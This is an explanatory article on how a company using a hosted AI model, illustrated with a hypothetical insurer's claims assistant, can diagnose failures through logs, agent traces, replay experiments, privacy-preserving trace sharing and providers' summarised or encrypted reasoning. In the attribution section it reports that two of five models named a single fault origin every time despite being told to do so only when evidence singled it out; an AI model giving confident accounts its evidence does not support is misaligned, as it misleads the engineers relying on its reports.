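# Diagnostic access for organisations that deploy AI models they do not host

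## What a deployer has to find out when a hosted model fails

Many organisations build products on artificial intelligence models that run on another company's computers. Such an organisation is a *deployer*, and the model, which it reaches over a network interface (an API), is a *hosted model*. The company that develops the model and makes it available is the *provider*. If a separate cloud company runs the machines, that company is the *host*. When the product fails, the deployer has to answer for the failure but has only part of the evidence. *Diagnostic access* is whatever lets the deployer find the cause: its own records, figures returned with the model's answer, the provider's records, or the inner workings of the model.

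A hypothetical insurer runs its claims assistant on a hosted model. The assistant reads each claim and looks up the customer's policy. It then recommends payment, rejects the claim, asks the customer a question or passes the case to staff. It works well for months. Then customers with valid claims start to receive rejections, and the insurer's engineers think of five possible causes.

| Possible cause | Where the fault lies | Repair that would confirm it |
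|---|---|---|
| The insurer's own system retrieved the wrong document, such as an expired policy | The insurer's software | Supply the right document |
| A default setting changed | The insurer's or the provider's software | Set the old value explicitly |
| A serving fault corrupted outputs | The provider's or host's machines | Mend the machines |
| The provider updated the model without notice | The version of the model | Go back to the old version |
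| The model learned a bad association in training | The model itself | Train the association away |

Any of these could produce the same rejection letter. The bad association might even have been in the assistant from the start and caused no harm until a new kind of claim came in.

Faults on the provider's side do occur. Anthropic, which provides the Claude models, lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding product in March 2026 and reversed the change a month later, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A misconfigured server corrupted the output of several Claude models in August and September 2025, according to InfoQ (2025). Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), stayed open until 17 September. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found 37 suspected changes through hourly checks on 189 model services over more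 than four months.

### From the claim to the answer

A claim first reaches the *harness*, the software around the model that sets its instructions, memory, tools and settings. The harness builds one long text from the insurer's standing instructions, the claim, the policy clauses it retrieves from a database and a list of tools the model can call. It sends this text to the provider with the name of a model and some settings.

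The model name may be an alias, which the provider can point at a new version at any time. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) counted ten documented releases in nineteen months behind the name `deepseek-chat`. The provider's software may also add its own instructions, pass the text through safety filters and choose which machines will handle it. A machine then processes the request in a *batch* with other customers' requests.

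Only now does the model's own computation begin. The text enters it as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model produces its answer one token at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial for non-specialists, work through a toy case close to the insurer's. The input is three tokens, "refund order please", and the model has just four possible next tokens: `lookup_order`, `escalate_case`, `ask_clarify` and `deny_request`. (A real model has tens or hundreds of thousands, and would split such names into smaller pieces.)

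From the three input tokens the toy model computes two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5. Numbers of this sort, which arise inside the model while it processes one particular input, are *activations*. The model combines them with its *weights*, the numbers that training fixed and that stay the same from one request to the next. For `deny_request` the weights are −1.0 and 0.0, so its score is (−1.0 × 1.0) + (0.0 × 0.5) = −1.0. For `lookup_order` they are 2.0 and 1.0, which gives 2.5. Such a raw score is a *logit*. A function named *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

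pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that spreads the probability more evenly as it rises.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| `escalate_case` | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| `ask_clarify` | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
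| `deny_request` | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A *log-probability*, or *logprob*, is the logarithm of one of these probabilities. At T = 1, the logprob is about −0.45 for `lookup_order` and −3.95 for `deny_request`. A token with a logprob closer to zero is more likely.

Next, software picks one token at random, weighted by the probabilities, or takes the most likely one if the temperature is zero. It adds that token to the text, and the whole computation runs again for the next one. When the answer is complete, the harness parses it as an action and carries it out. One different token here can lead to a different tool call, which returns different information and so affects every later step, whereas in a chat, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, it may only change the wording.

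The toy case also shows how two very different faults can look alike from outside. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes a denial about four times as likely without changing any weights. A bad association would be in the weights, which would raise the score of `deny_request` whenever a claim has some harmless feature, such as a handwritten receipt. Changing the weights requires further training, which is called *fine-tuning* when a finished model is trained on chosen examples.

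### The four steps of a diagnosis

*Diagnosis* here means detecting a failure, locating the part at fault, explaining why that part failed, and confirming the explanation with a repair that works.

Detecting a failure is often hard. The insurer has to notice that valid claims are failing more often than they used to, which requires a record of the earlier failure rate. Even a provider can struggle to do this. Anthropic admits that in the spring 2026 case, it was at first hard to tell complaints from normal user feedback, and that neither internal use nor test suites initially reproduced the problems.

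Locating the fault means identifying which part of the request's path it lies on, and explaining it means saying what went wrong there. For example, renewed policies may have received new numbers while the search went on matching the old ones. A plausible explanation can still be false, so the deployer also needs to test it with a repair. A good test changes only the suspected part. If the insurer switches to a rival provider's model and the rejections stop, its customers are better off, but the switch has replaced the default settings, the machines, the version and the weights at once. The engineers have some reason to stop suspecting their own database, but they know little more about the cause.

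If the fault is a wrong document, the insurer can take all of these steps alone. If it is a serving fault, the insurer can detect the bad rejections and perhaps rule out its own software, but then it has to wait for someone else. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), written from the deployer's side, explains that a change in behaviour could come from new weights, altered safety policies, changes in the serving system or ordinary randomness, and that providers rarely publish enough to tell these apart.

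### Why repeating a request may prove little

When an engineer resends a failed claim to a hosted model, the second run can differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the fault. This makes resending, an engineer's first instinct, less reliable than it is with ordinary software, where it usually works.

One reason is the random draw. If a denial has the toy probability of 0.019, a single repeat will fail to reproduce it 98 times in 100, and the insurer would need about 155 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some providers accept a *seed*, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model must produce the same tokens if they have the same weights, input, software and random sequence, and if their arithmetic behaves identically. A hosted service does not guarantee those conditions.

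A hosted model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove chance. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers add in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling together, and a customer can neither see nor control that number. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Rewriting the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition made all 1,000 answers identical. The rewritten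 routines were slower, however, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for the same work in a separate test on a smaller model.

Rounding differences of this size change the chosen token only where the two top scores are nearly equal, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. For the insurer, that presumably means borderline claims. Answers can change even without other customers' traffic. In the experiments in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), every request ran alone, but answers could still change when the server reused stored work from an earlier request that began with the same text, a common way to save time.

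The system may also have changed since the failure. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a seed reduces variation within one version of a model but does not keep that version in service. They examined nine providers and found none that lets an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one described in the published safety evaluations. Someone may also have corrected the insurer's policy database, in which case repeating the request would send the model a different document.

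These sources of variation are easy to confuse. Chishti and colleagues report that a database function written by one Claude model passed all their tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which they take as a hint of an unannounced change in infrastructure. They may be right, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, by hand, through a web interface that gave no control over randomness, so chance would explain the result just as well. The insurer would do better to run many claims many times each and compare rejection rates. Even if the rate clearly rose, the insurer would know only that something had changed, not what.

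### How much an outsider can see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access to AI systems by what it exposes. *Black-box* access lets a person choose inputs and see outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal values, such as logprobs. *White-box* access exposes the weights and activations and allows fine-tuning. *Outside-the-box* access provides information about how a model was trained, configured, served and tested. The boundaries are not strict, and Casper and colleagues would class a limited view of activations as grey-box.

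Access to a model's weights does not include every other kind of access. In the paper's table of techniques, white-box access does not allow study of the training data or the developer's methods, and outside-the-box access does not allow queries to the model. The insurer could have a full copy of the weights and still learn nothing about the machine that garbled last Tuesday's answers.

By default, the insurer has complete access to its own harness but only black-box access to the provider's side, sometimes with logprobs. This is still useful, since its engineers can read retrieved documents. But Casper and colleagues observe that black-box access prevents anyone from studying a system's components separately. For instance, an outsider cannot test a safety filter apart from the model behind it, so a refusal from the filter may look like one from the model.

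Providers keep the view this narrow partly for commercial reasons and partly as a matter of safety policy. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named the policy, under which a developer controls how users interact with an AI system to prevent them from using it harmfully or getting around the controls by modifying or copying it. An early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API. Shevlane points out that a model is both a file of information and a working tool. A developer who releases the file can never recall it, and recipients can pass it on. A developer who provides access only to the tool can limit that access and revoke it. Structured access was not designed to help customers trace faults, but it doesn't rule this out. Shevlane warns against equating it with secrecy, and suggests that academic researchers could run tests on a private model's internals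 without being given a copy of the model.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines how much access outside researchers need, drawing on 66 AI safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers. Only six of the papers used an API alone, and five of those were evaluations, which measure what a model does. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, used an API alone. Eight of the interviewees complained of missing information about the models they studied. In one case, an author published an explanation that attributed a model's behaviour to a particular training method, then heard from several credible sources that the provider had not used that method on that model. An insurer that deploys a hosted model runs the same risk if it guesses at the provider's side of the system.

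One proposed remedy is a "research API" that would let researchers identify the model they are using, see its logits, keep using old versions, fine-tune models and compare related models within a family. Only researchers who had earned trust would get access to the most sensitive parts.

### What sets a deployer apart

A deployer could use much of that list, especially the stable versions and a clear answer about which model is running. A researcher who lacks access can switch to another question or model, as several of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees had done, but the insurer has to investigate this failure because it is in its live product.

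The insurer already has actual claims that the model got wrong, along with the text that went to the model and, once staff have reviewed the claims, the right answers. An auditor typically has to search an enormous space of possible inputs for failures that may never have happened, although several proposals would give auditors access to more of the model than any customer sees. Discussions of access tend to overlook the insurer's advantage. A few hundred wrongly rejected claims are a better starting point for diagnosis than most outside investigators ever get.

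But the insurer has little time. Customers are losing money, and it owes them correct decisions and may legally owe them an explanation. It has to decide within hours whether to switch the assistant off, probably long before anyone can say what went wrong.

A deployer also has no special standing with the provider. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) lists the groups to which a developer might grant different kinds of access: its own staff, governments and their safety institutes, trusted auditors and industry partners, researchers, and the general public. Deployers are not among them. A very large deployer might negotiate access as an industry partner, but an ordinary insurer gets the same access as the public, plus whatever its contract adds.

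## Interaction logs and agent traces

The insurer doesn't need anyone's permission to record everything that passes between its own software and the model. This record, called an *interaction log*, contains what the harness sent, what the model returned, the settings and the times. When the assistant takes several steps on a claim, the log of the whole run, including each tool call and its result, is called an *agent trace*.

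### What each field rules out

Logs help mostly by ruling out possible causes of a fault. When a system wrongly rejects a claim, an engineer can trace the request through each component and eliminate those that the log shows worked correctly. If the log is missing a field needed to check a component, the engineer can't rule that component out.

| What to record | What an investigator can rule out with it |
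|---|---|
| The complete text sent to the model | A missing instruction or a wrong document, if the right ones are there |
| Each retrieved document, with its version | An out-of-date database entry |
| The model's output before the harness parses it | A parsing error that turned a sound answer into a rejection |
| Each tool call, its arguments and its result | A tool that failed or returned another customer's data |
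| Every setting, including those left at their defaults | A change in the insurer's own settings |
| The model name requested and the name returned | An openly declared change of version |
| The request identifier that came back with the answer | Nothing by itself, but it helps the provider find the call |
| Start and end times | A cause that began only after the first bad rejection |

Developers can easily get the first row wrong by saving only the customer's message and the assistant's reply. That record omits the longer text that the harness built, which is where an expired policy would appear. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark, TraceElephant, which reports gains of up to 76.5% in locating faults when the trace includes the agents' inputs and context as well as their outputs.

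Settings and model names are also easy to record badly. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) prints a sample record from a coding agent. The model field contains the alias `claude-3-7-sonnet-latest`, although the paper gives the dated version elsewhere, and the settings field is empty. If the provider had pointed the alias at a new version or changed a default, the record would have looked the same. The insurer would do better to set every value explicitly, request a dated version where the provider offers one, and save the model name that comes back. That name is still only the provider's label, and Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders cannot check it.

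Timestamps become useful when engineers can compare many records. One mistaken rejection at 14:05 means little, but if the rejection rate doubled on the afternoon when the insurer moved its policy database, the engineers should look at the move first. If the rate doubled on a day when nobody at the insurer changed anything, they should check the provider's incident page.

Deployers can record all this using OpenTelemetry, an open, vendor-neutral standard for recording what software does while it runs. It divides a run into *spans*, one per operation. Each span has a start, an end, a status and a link to the operation that triggered it, so an engineer can trace a bad answer back to the search that supplied it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardise field names so that different companies' tools can read the same records. For example, `gen_ai.request.model` holds the model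 name that the harness requested, and `gen_ai.response.model` holds the name returned in the response. Recording the prompts and answers themselves is optional, and the conventions include a warning that this content may contain personal data. The conventions still had "Development" status in October 2026, according to *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A companion set of conventions, OpenInference, covers retrieval and tool use in AI applications, and Deshpande and colleagues used it for their traces.

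### Detecting a failure and locating it

A thin log may show that something failed without showing where. To measure this gap, Zhu and Pu generated 312 traces of small automated workflows that update a ticket, a document or an order, and planted a fault in 216 of them. In each faulty run, one component picks a reference to the wrong record. Because the reference is valid, another component can use it some steps later to update the wrong record without an error, and only a check at the end catches the mismatch. The insurer's assistant would fail similarly if it picked an old policy number at its second step and rejected the claim at its ninth.

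Five frontier models then read the traces. With every field visible, they identified the step where the fault began in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. When Zhu and Pu kept only the fields with a direct generic equivalent in OpenTelemetry, the models still detected failures almost perfectly but located the origin in at most 0.5% of cases. This result overstates OpenTelemetry's limitations, because Zhu and Pu chose the subset themselves and chose it conservatively. A deployer that also records content under the same conventions has more information for locating a fault.

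The most important field was the decision, which records the reference the component selected. Zhu and Pu built the faulty runs in pairs that differ in where the fault entered. Without the decision field, the two runs in a pair look identical, so any reader could only guess between them, and the models got none right. They also gave the models evidence that fitted two origins equally well and told them to name one only if the evidence singled it out. Two of the five models named one every time. An engineer who asks a model to find the fault in an incomplete log may therefore get a confident answer that the log doesn't support.

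Detection was this easy because each trace ended with a check that recorded the failure. A claims assistant has no such check, and its traces end the same way whether a rejection was right or wrong. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied these *silent failures* in simulated airline and retail service agents. They asked a model with 24 billion parameters, small by current standards, whether each run had succeeded. It called 99% of the runs failures, although about a tenth had succeeded, and its stated confidence ranked the runs no better than chance. Counting steps worked better, since failing runs tended to be longer, but in the retail runs alone the count was only slightly better than chance. A stronger model might do well at this task. Until the insurer has tested one, it needs outcomes from outside the log, such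 as appeals and staff reviews, to know which traces to open.

### Programs that name the faulty step

Deshpande and colleagues paid engineers to mark the errors in a set of traces, which took 30 to 40 minutes per trace. At that rate, one person would need about a month to get through 300 rejected claims of similar complexity. *Automated failure attribution* uses a program, usually a language model, to read the trace and identify the step at fault.

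Much of this research builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of AI agents. For each run, annotators marked the agent responsible and the *decisive error step*, the earliest mistake that settled the outcome. The 126 runs by algorithm-designed teams average 8.7 steps, and the 58 by hand-built systems average 51.6. The original paper tested three ways for a model to find the error: reading the whole trace at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving it and choosing the half with the error. Naagarajan and Streif report that its best results identified the decisive step in 25.5% of the shorter runs and 8.8% of the longer ones. Always blaming the last step would have scored 12% on the longer runs.

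TRAIL, from the same year, is closer to what a deployer handles. Its 148 traces are raw OpenTelemetry-style records of single agents and small teams of agents that fix software or search for information. Annotators found 841 errors in the traces and sorted them into reasoning errors (such as inventing a tool's output), planning errors (such as losing track of the goal) and system errors (such as a rate limit). About 42% of the errors were badly formatted output or ignored instructions. System errors were rare, but Deshpande and colleagues warn that they can be catastrophic. TRAIL also tested whether eight models could name the location and category of each error. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, getting both right for 18% of errors in the search tasks and 5% in the software tasks. The software traces were too long for three of the models to read at all. The models tested date from spring 2025, and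 current ones can read far longer inputs.

More recent results are better but still poor. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reran ten earlier methods on current models and added a new one. The new method works backwards from the final output, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or names that recur across steps. A single prompt then has the model identify the decisive step, using full records of the steps reached this way and a brief outline of the rest, with repeated passages cut.

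| Test set | Average steps | Model that reads the trace | Reading everything at once | CoLFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | about 22 | GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.8% | 46.7% |
| Who&When | about 22 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.3% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA | 156 | GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.1% | 23.6% |

The Who&When figures assume that the program also receives the right answer to the task. This is a fair assumption for the insurer, which would have the answer for any claim its staff had reviewed. LongRCA, a 2026 set of 1,140 much longer runs, came without answers. CoLFA used about 7,000 tokens per Who&When trace, compared with 141,000 for the rival that used the most. On the 58 longer Who&When runs, an earlier method named RAFFLES was more accurate than CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 36.2% against 32.8%. In all of these tests, the named step was wrong more often than not.

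Programs are better at identifying the agent responsible than the step where the run went wrong. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, CoLFA named the right agent in 69.6% of the Who&When runs. Naming the agent is much easier, however, because even the longer runs involve fewer than six agents on average. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-4o, identified the right agent in about 60% of those runs but the right step in only 7%. If the insurer's assistant had separate agents for retrieval and for decisions, a program might correctly identify the retrieval agent as responsible but give a made-up reason.

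The scores also depend on what the annotators counted as the faulty step, and often there may be no such step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed service runs to find the action after which success became impossible, and found one in only 66 of them. In most of the rest, the agent stopped and handed the task back while it could still have finished. By convention, annotators label those runs at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. On three of their test sets, a rule that always names the last step, without reading the trace, was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, more often than any method they tried there. In TRAIL, by contrast, they counted more than one marked error in 81% of 143 traces.

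Deliberately causing failures can give firmer labels. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor to Who&When, replays the first part of a successful run exactly and then injects one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps a run only if the injected error turns success into failure. The resulting dataset has 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, each with a known cause. A deployer could do the same on a small scale by planting an expired policy in a few dozen old claims that the assistant had decided correctly, then checking whether the attribution program finds it.

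### Whether the named step caused the failure

When a program marks the same step as a human annotator, this shows only that it agrees with the annotator's judgement of the transcript. People who read a transcript knowing the outcome tend to notice the first thing that looks wrong, which may not have affected the outcome.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replaced the opinion with a measurement. They restart the agent many times from each of several points in a failed run and count how often it then succeeds. If hₜ is the history up to step t, the value of that history and the loss at step t are:

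V(hₜ) = Pr(success | the agent continues from hₜ)

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

The losses add up to the agent's chance of success at the start, because a failed run ends with a chance of zero. With invented numbers, one of the insurer's rejected claims might look like this:

| The assistant has just | Chance of a correct decision | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| started | 0.80 | |
| read the claim | 0.80 | 0.00 |
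| searched the policies | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| settled on the expired policy | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| quoted an exclusion from it | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| rejected the claim | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Most of the loss (0.55 of the 0.80, or 69%) came one step before the quoted exclusion. A reader would probably blame the exclusion because that is where the reasoning becomes visibly wrong.

In their main experiment, Shen and colleagues ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 software tasks and examined 47 failed runs, with an average of 331 restarts for each. They asked four models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, to mark the first mistake in each failed run. The models marked 162 steps and answered "no mistake" 26 times. At 107 of the 162 steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step where it fell most. The two GPT-6 judges also marked a mistake in eight of ten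 runs that had succeeded. A human engineer marked a mistake in only one of those ten runs, but when Shen and colleagues tested ten steps the engineer had marked, they found no fall in the chance of success at five of them.

This casts doubt on much of the attribution literature, including the rising scores on Who&When, because a method can agree with the annotators more often without getting better at finding causes. The evidence comes from coding agents on tasks they sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so it may not apply to a short claims workflow where the wrong document is obvious. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether correcting the steps CoLFA identifies would make the runs succeed.

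Restarting a run requires no access to the model's internals. The insurer's harness holds the message history, so it can send the first three steps of a failed run back to the hosted model 50 times and count the rejections. The result means little if the model or the policy database has changed in the meantime. Shen and colleagues used open models that could not change between runs, but reconstructed only 70 of 94 runs exactly because some programs print different values each time.

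Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, want such experiments to become the norm. They argue that labelling a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. An investigator should restore the state in the middle of the run, change only the suspected part of the history, and let the agent continue. The restoration also needs checking. In a test without a language model, they restored 24 saved states whose digital fingerprints matched the originals. At the higher of two simulated rates of tool failure, 20 of the 24 continued differently from the original run because the snapshots had left out the position in a random-number sequence. With a hosted model, the insurer would again have to compare rates across repeated runs, some of which should leave the history unaltered.

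Changing the history can also begin to explain why the model took a step, which identifying the step alone cannot do. If the assistant pays the claim when engineers remove a handwritten receipt and rejects it again when they put the receipt back, the receipt is part of the reason for the rejection. Some of these effects would be hard to guess from a transcript. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, models openly corrected a wrong statement 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the same words were presented as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory instead of the model's own earlier thoughts. An assistant that has written down the wrong policy number may therefore keep using it simply because it appears in the assistant's own earlier reasoning.

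This kind of explanation identifies only which features of the input affect the model's output. The insurer could have receipts typed up before they reach the model, and if the rejections stopped, it would know the fix had worked. It would still not know what the model had learned about handwriting, or which other harmless features have the same effect.

### Sharing a trace without exposing the customer

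The insurer will eventually want to show a trace to someone else, such as a consultant or the provider's support staff. A claims trace is full of names, addresses and medical details, so the obvious precaution is to remove them first. Xu and colleagues tested this precaution and found that it protected privacy poorly and impaired the diagnosis.

They built three data-processing workflows with invented customers and planted seven kinds of fault in them. In one case, the workflow should have delivered 64 records belonging to customer A, but its filter selected customer B, so the output contained 16 of B's records. A diagnostic program reads an exported version of the trace and may propose a small change to the configuration. A second program, which holds the original data, applies the change and runs the workflow again. A case counts as a success only if the final output is correct.

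In the raw trace, the diagnostic program finds a request for customer A next to rows that belong to B. It changes the filter to match the request, and the second run returns the correct 64 records. Pattern-based redaction replaces strings that look like e-mail addresses or account keys with placeholders. The program then can't tell whether the rows match the request, so it changes nothing and B's records stay in the output. The redaction also misses an encoded copy of A's e-mail address in a notification elsewhere in the trace, and anyone who decodes it can identify the customer.

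The full test had 240 runs, 210 with a planted fault. For each version of the trace, Xu and colleagues also ran a string-matching attack to try to pick the requested customer from a list of 32.

| Version of the trace | Correct output, out of 210 faulty runs | Customer singled out, out of 240 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 210 | 65 |
| Pattern-based redaction | 140 | 225 |
| Identifying fields deleted | 140 | 221 |
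| Counts and other metadata only | 115 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 |
| Consistent pseudonyms | 210 | 0 |

Twenty of the 210 faulty runs produced correct output without any repair, so the raw traces led to 190 actual repairs and the redacted ones to 120. The raw traces exposed the requested customer in all 240 runs, so their low figure of 65 does not mean that they protect anyone. They often exposed other customers as well, and the attack could not tell which one was the requested customer. Redaction removed many of the other names but left the requested customer's name in place.

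*Comparison facts* keep the useful evidence without the names. The program that exports the trace has access to the raw data but reports only the result of each comparison, for instance that none of the rows belong to the requested customer. For the insurer, the program might report that the retrieved policy belongs to the claimant but was not in force on the date of the accident, which would be enough to direct an engineer to the right part of the search code. Consistent pseudonyms instead let the recipient make the comparison, by replacing each identifier with the same made-up token wherever it occurs in a run.

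Neither fully prevents customers from being identified. Every version of the trace included row counts, so an attacker who already knew how many records each customer had could single out the customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever version was shared. Removing seven count fields from the comparison facts stopped this attack without preventing any repairs. In one of the three workflows, pseudonyms also made it easier to tell that two traces concerned the same customer.

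Another weakness of comparison facts is that someone has to decide in advance what to compare. Xu and colleagues wrote a second diagnostic program independently of the first and tried it on 42 other faulty runs. It succeeded on all 42 with pseudonyms but on only 39 with comparison facts. Two of the three failures occurred because the facts left out a setting the program needed. A deployer that shares only comparison facts may therefore omit the evidence for faults that nobody foresaw.

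All the data and faults in this study are synthetic, and the diagnostic programs chose from a short list of permitted repairs. Xu and colleagues point out that their pseudonyms covered the same forms of identifier that the attack searched for, so the zeros in the table show little more than that the coverage was complete. Real claims would be harder to protect, because a description of an accident can identify someone without naming them, and an agent also writes a lot of free text. When Xu and colleagues had a small language model run the workflows, its explanations, tool calls and tool results were enough to expose the customer in 127 of 144 runs, even with the identifying fields deleted. The insurer would probably do best to keep raw traces in-house with tightly restricted access, for as long as its legal duties allow or require, and to send out comparison facts or pseudonyms, adding details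 when the recipient asks.

### What remains hidden

Suppose the insurer has done all of this well. For one wrongly rejected claim, the log shows that the text sent to the model included the right policy, that the lookup returned the right data, and that nobody at the insurer had changed the settings. The model's raw output is a denial, so the parser did not cause the error. The engineers have ruled out a fault in their own system, which they could not have done without the log.

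Four of the five possible causes remain: a default that the provider changed and the insurer had never set for itself, a server fault, an unannounced update, and a bad association from training. All four appear in the trace as a sound request followed by a wrong answer. A sudden rise in rejections, with no change in the kind of claims coming in, makes a bad association slightly less likely, because it would have been in the model from the start. It does not distinguish an update from a server fault, since both can begin suddenly.

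The insurer's log may also not show what the model read, even if it contains the complete text the insurer sent, because the provider may alter a request before passing it to the model. The insurer's trace records everything from the provider's receipt of the request to the returned answer as a single span with a start time, an end time and a request identifier. Any record of what happened in between is in the provider's own logs.

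## The model's written reasoning

Most current models write out some reasoning before they answer. They produce this *reasoning text* one token at a time, as they do the answer, and the answer builds on it. It is the only thing from inside that single span that the insurer might receive in plain words. If the text before a wrong rejection mentioned that the policy ended in March, the engineers would check the policy's dates. If it mentioned that handwritten receipts are often forged, they would suspect a bad association. But providers rarely return the full text, and even the full text can omit what determined the answer.

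### What providers return

A provider can return a model's reasoning in full, summarise it, encrypt it or leave it out. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned it in full, according to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, but Anthropic retired that model on 19 February 2026 (*Claude Platform*). The newer arrangements appear in Anthropic's *Thinking*, an OpenAI guide to reasoning models, and two Google pages on Gemini, *Gemini thinking* and the Korean-language *Gemini가 생각 중*.

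| Provider and models | Full text | Summary | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 5 and later | No | On request | With every block of reasoning |
| OpenAI, up to GPT-6.2 | No | On request, sometimes only after OpenAI has verified the organisation | By default, if OpenAI does not store the response |
| Google, Gemini 3 series | No | Through a setting, but it can come back empty | With every step of reasoning |

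The encrypted copy lets the model continue from its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's version is a long string called a *signature*. The deployer stores the signature and sends it back with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it before the model runs. The insurer may therefore hold a complete copy of the reasoning behind a wrong rejection but be unable to read it.

The summary is readable, but a separate model writes it. Anthropic states that the summary preserves the key ideas, but a deployer has nothing to compare it with. Summaries can also be missing. In a forum thread titled *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a developer posted a 2026 request to GPT-5.2 that asked for a summary and got an empty list. In an earlier thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply apparently from OpenAI's staff confirmed that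 the older o3 model sometimes omitted summaries, particularly when a request included tools, which the insurer's assistant uses on every claim.

On 16 March 2026, Anthropic introduced an option to omit the summary of a model's reasoning, and omission is now the default for Claude Opus 4.7 and later models. An insurer that has not requested summaries will find an empty field in its log when it looks up a failed claim. Anthropic describes no way to turn a stored signature into a summary, so the insurer has to request summaries in advance.

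The insurer might instead tell the model to write its reasoning into the answer. Some Claude models refuse such requests and label the refusal `reasoning_extraction`, so a badly worded instruction could itself cause claims to fail. It is probably safer to ask for the policy clause and the facts that support each decision. That gives the insurer a justification to check, although the model may have reached the decision in some other way.

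Some customers believe they could pay for the full text. McCanna writes in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that getting it requires an enterprise agreement with Anthropic. This seems to overstate an older offer. The 2025 documentation referred customers who needed the full output of Claude 4 models "in rare cases" to Anthropic's sales team, and AWS's *Extended thinking* referred Amazon's cloud customers to their account team. Neither page specified a type of contract. Anthropic's late 2026 page no longer mentions the offer and states that no display setting returns the raw reasoning. Anthropic may still make private exceptions, but an ordinary insurer can't count on one. McCanna rightly warns that a company should not promise anyone an audit trail of the model's reasoning, because its own logs don't contain one.

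### Replaying a run with encrypted reasoning

Encrypted reasoning also hinders replay experiments. Suppose the assistant read a handwritten receipt at its second step and rejected the claim at its ninth. The engineers would like to swap in a typed receipt, keep steps three to eight unchanged, and see whether the assistant still rejects the claim.

Recent Claude models don't allow this. The API checks whether anything before a block of reasoning has changed, and can return an error if it has. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI instead removes the affected reasoning, and can report the reason as `prefix_mismatch`. The model then continues without that reasoning, so engineers can't tell whether their edit or the missing reasoning affected the result.

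They can get around this by restarting the run just after the new receipt and letting the model redo all the later steps. This measures the receipt's total effect on the outcome, but doesn't separate its influence on the final decision from its influence on the steps in between. OpenAI's check also lets a deployer delete a whole item if the others stay unedited, so the engineers could at least take the receipt out.

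A consultant who receives the trace can do even less with it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5 works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one, and Claude Fable 5.2 has the same restriction. If the consultant replays the run from an unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning without returning an error, and the model may behave differently just because the reasoning is missing.

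### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

A dispute over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a good test of how much a customer can diagnose when the model's reasoning is hidden. In March and April 2026, many users complained that the agent had become careless. The most detailed complaint included statistics from 6,852 session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning.

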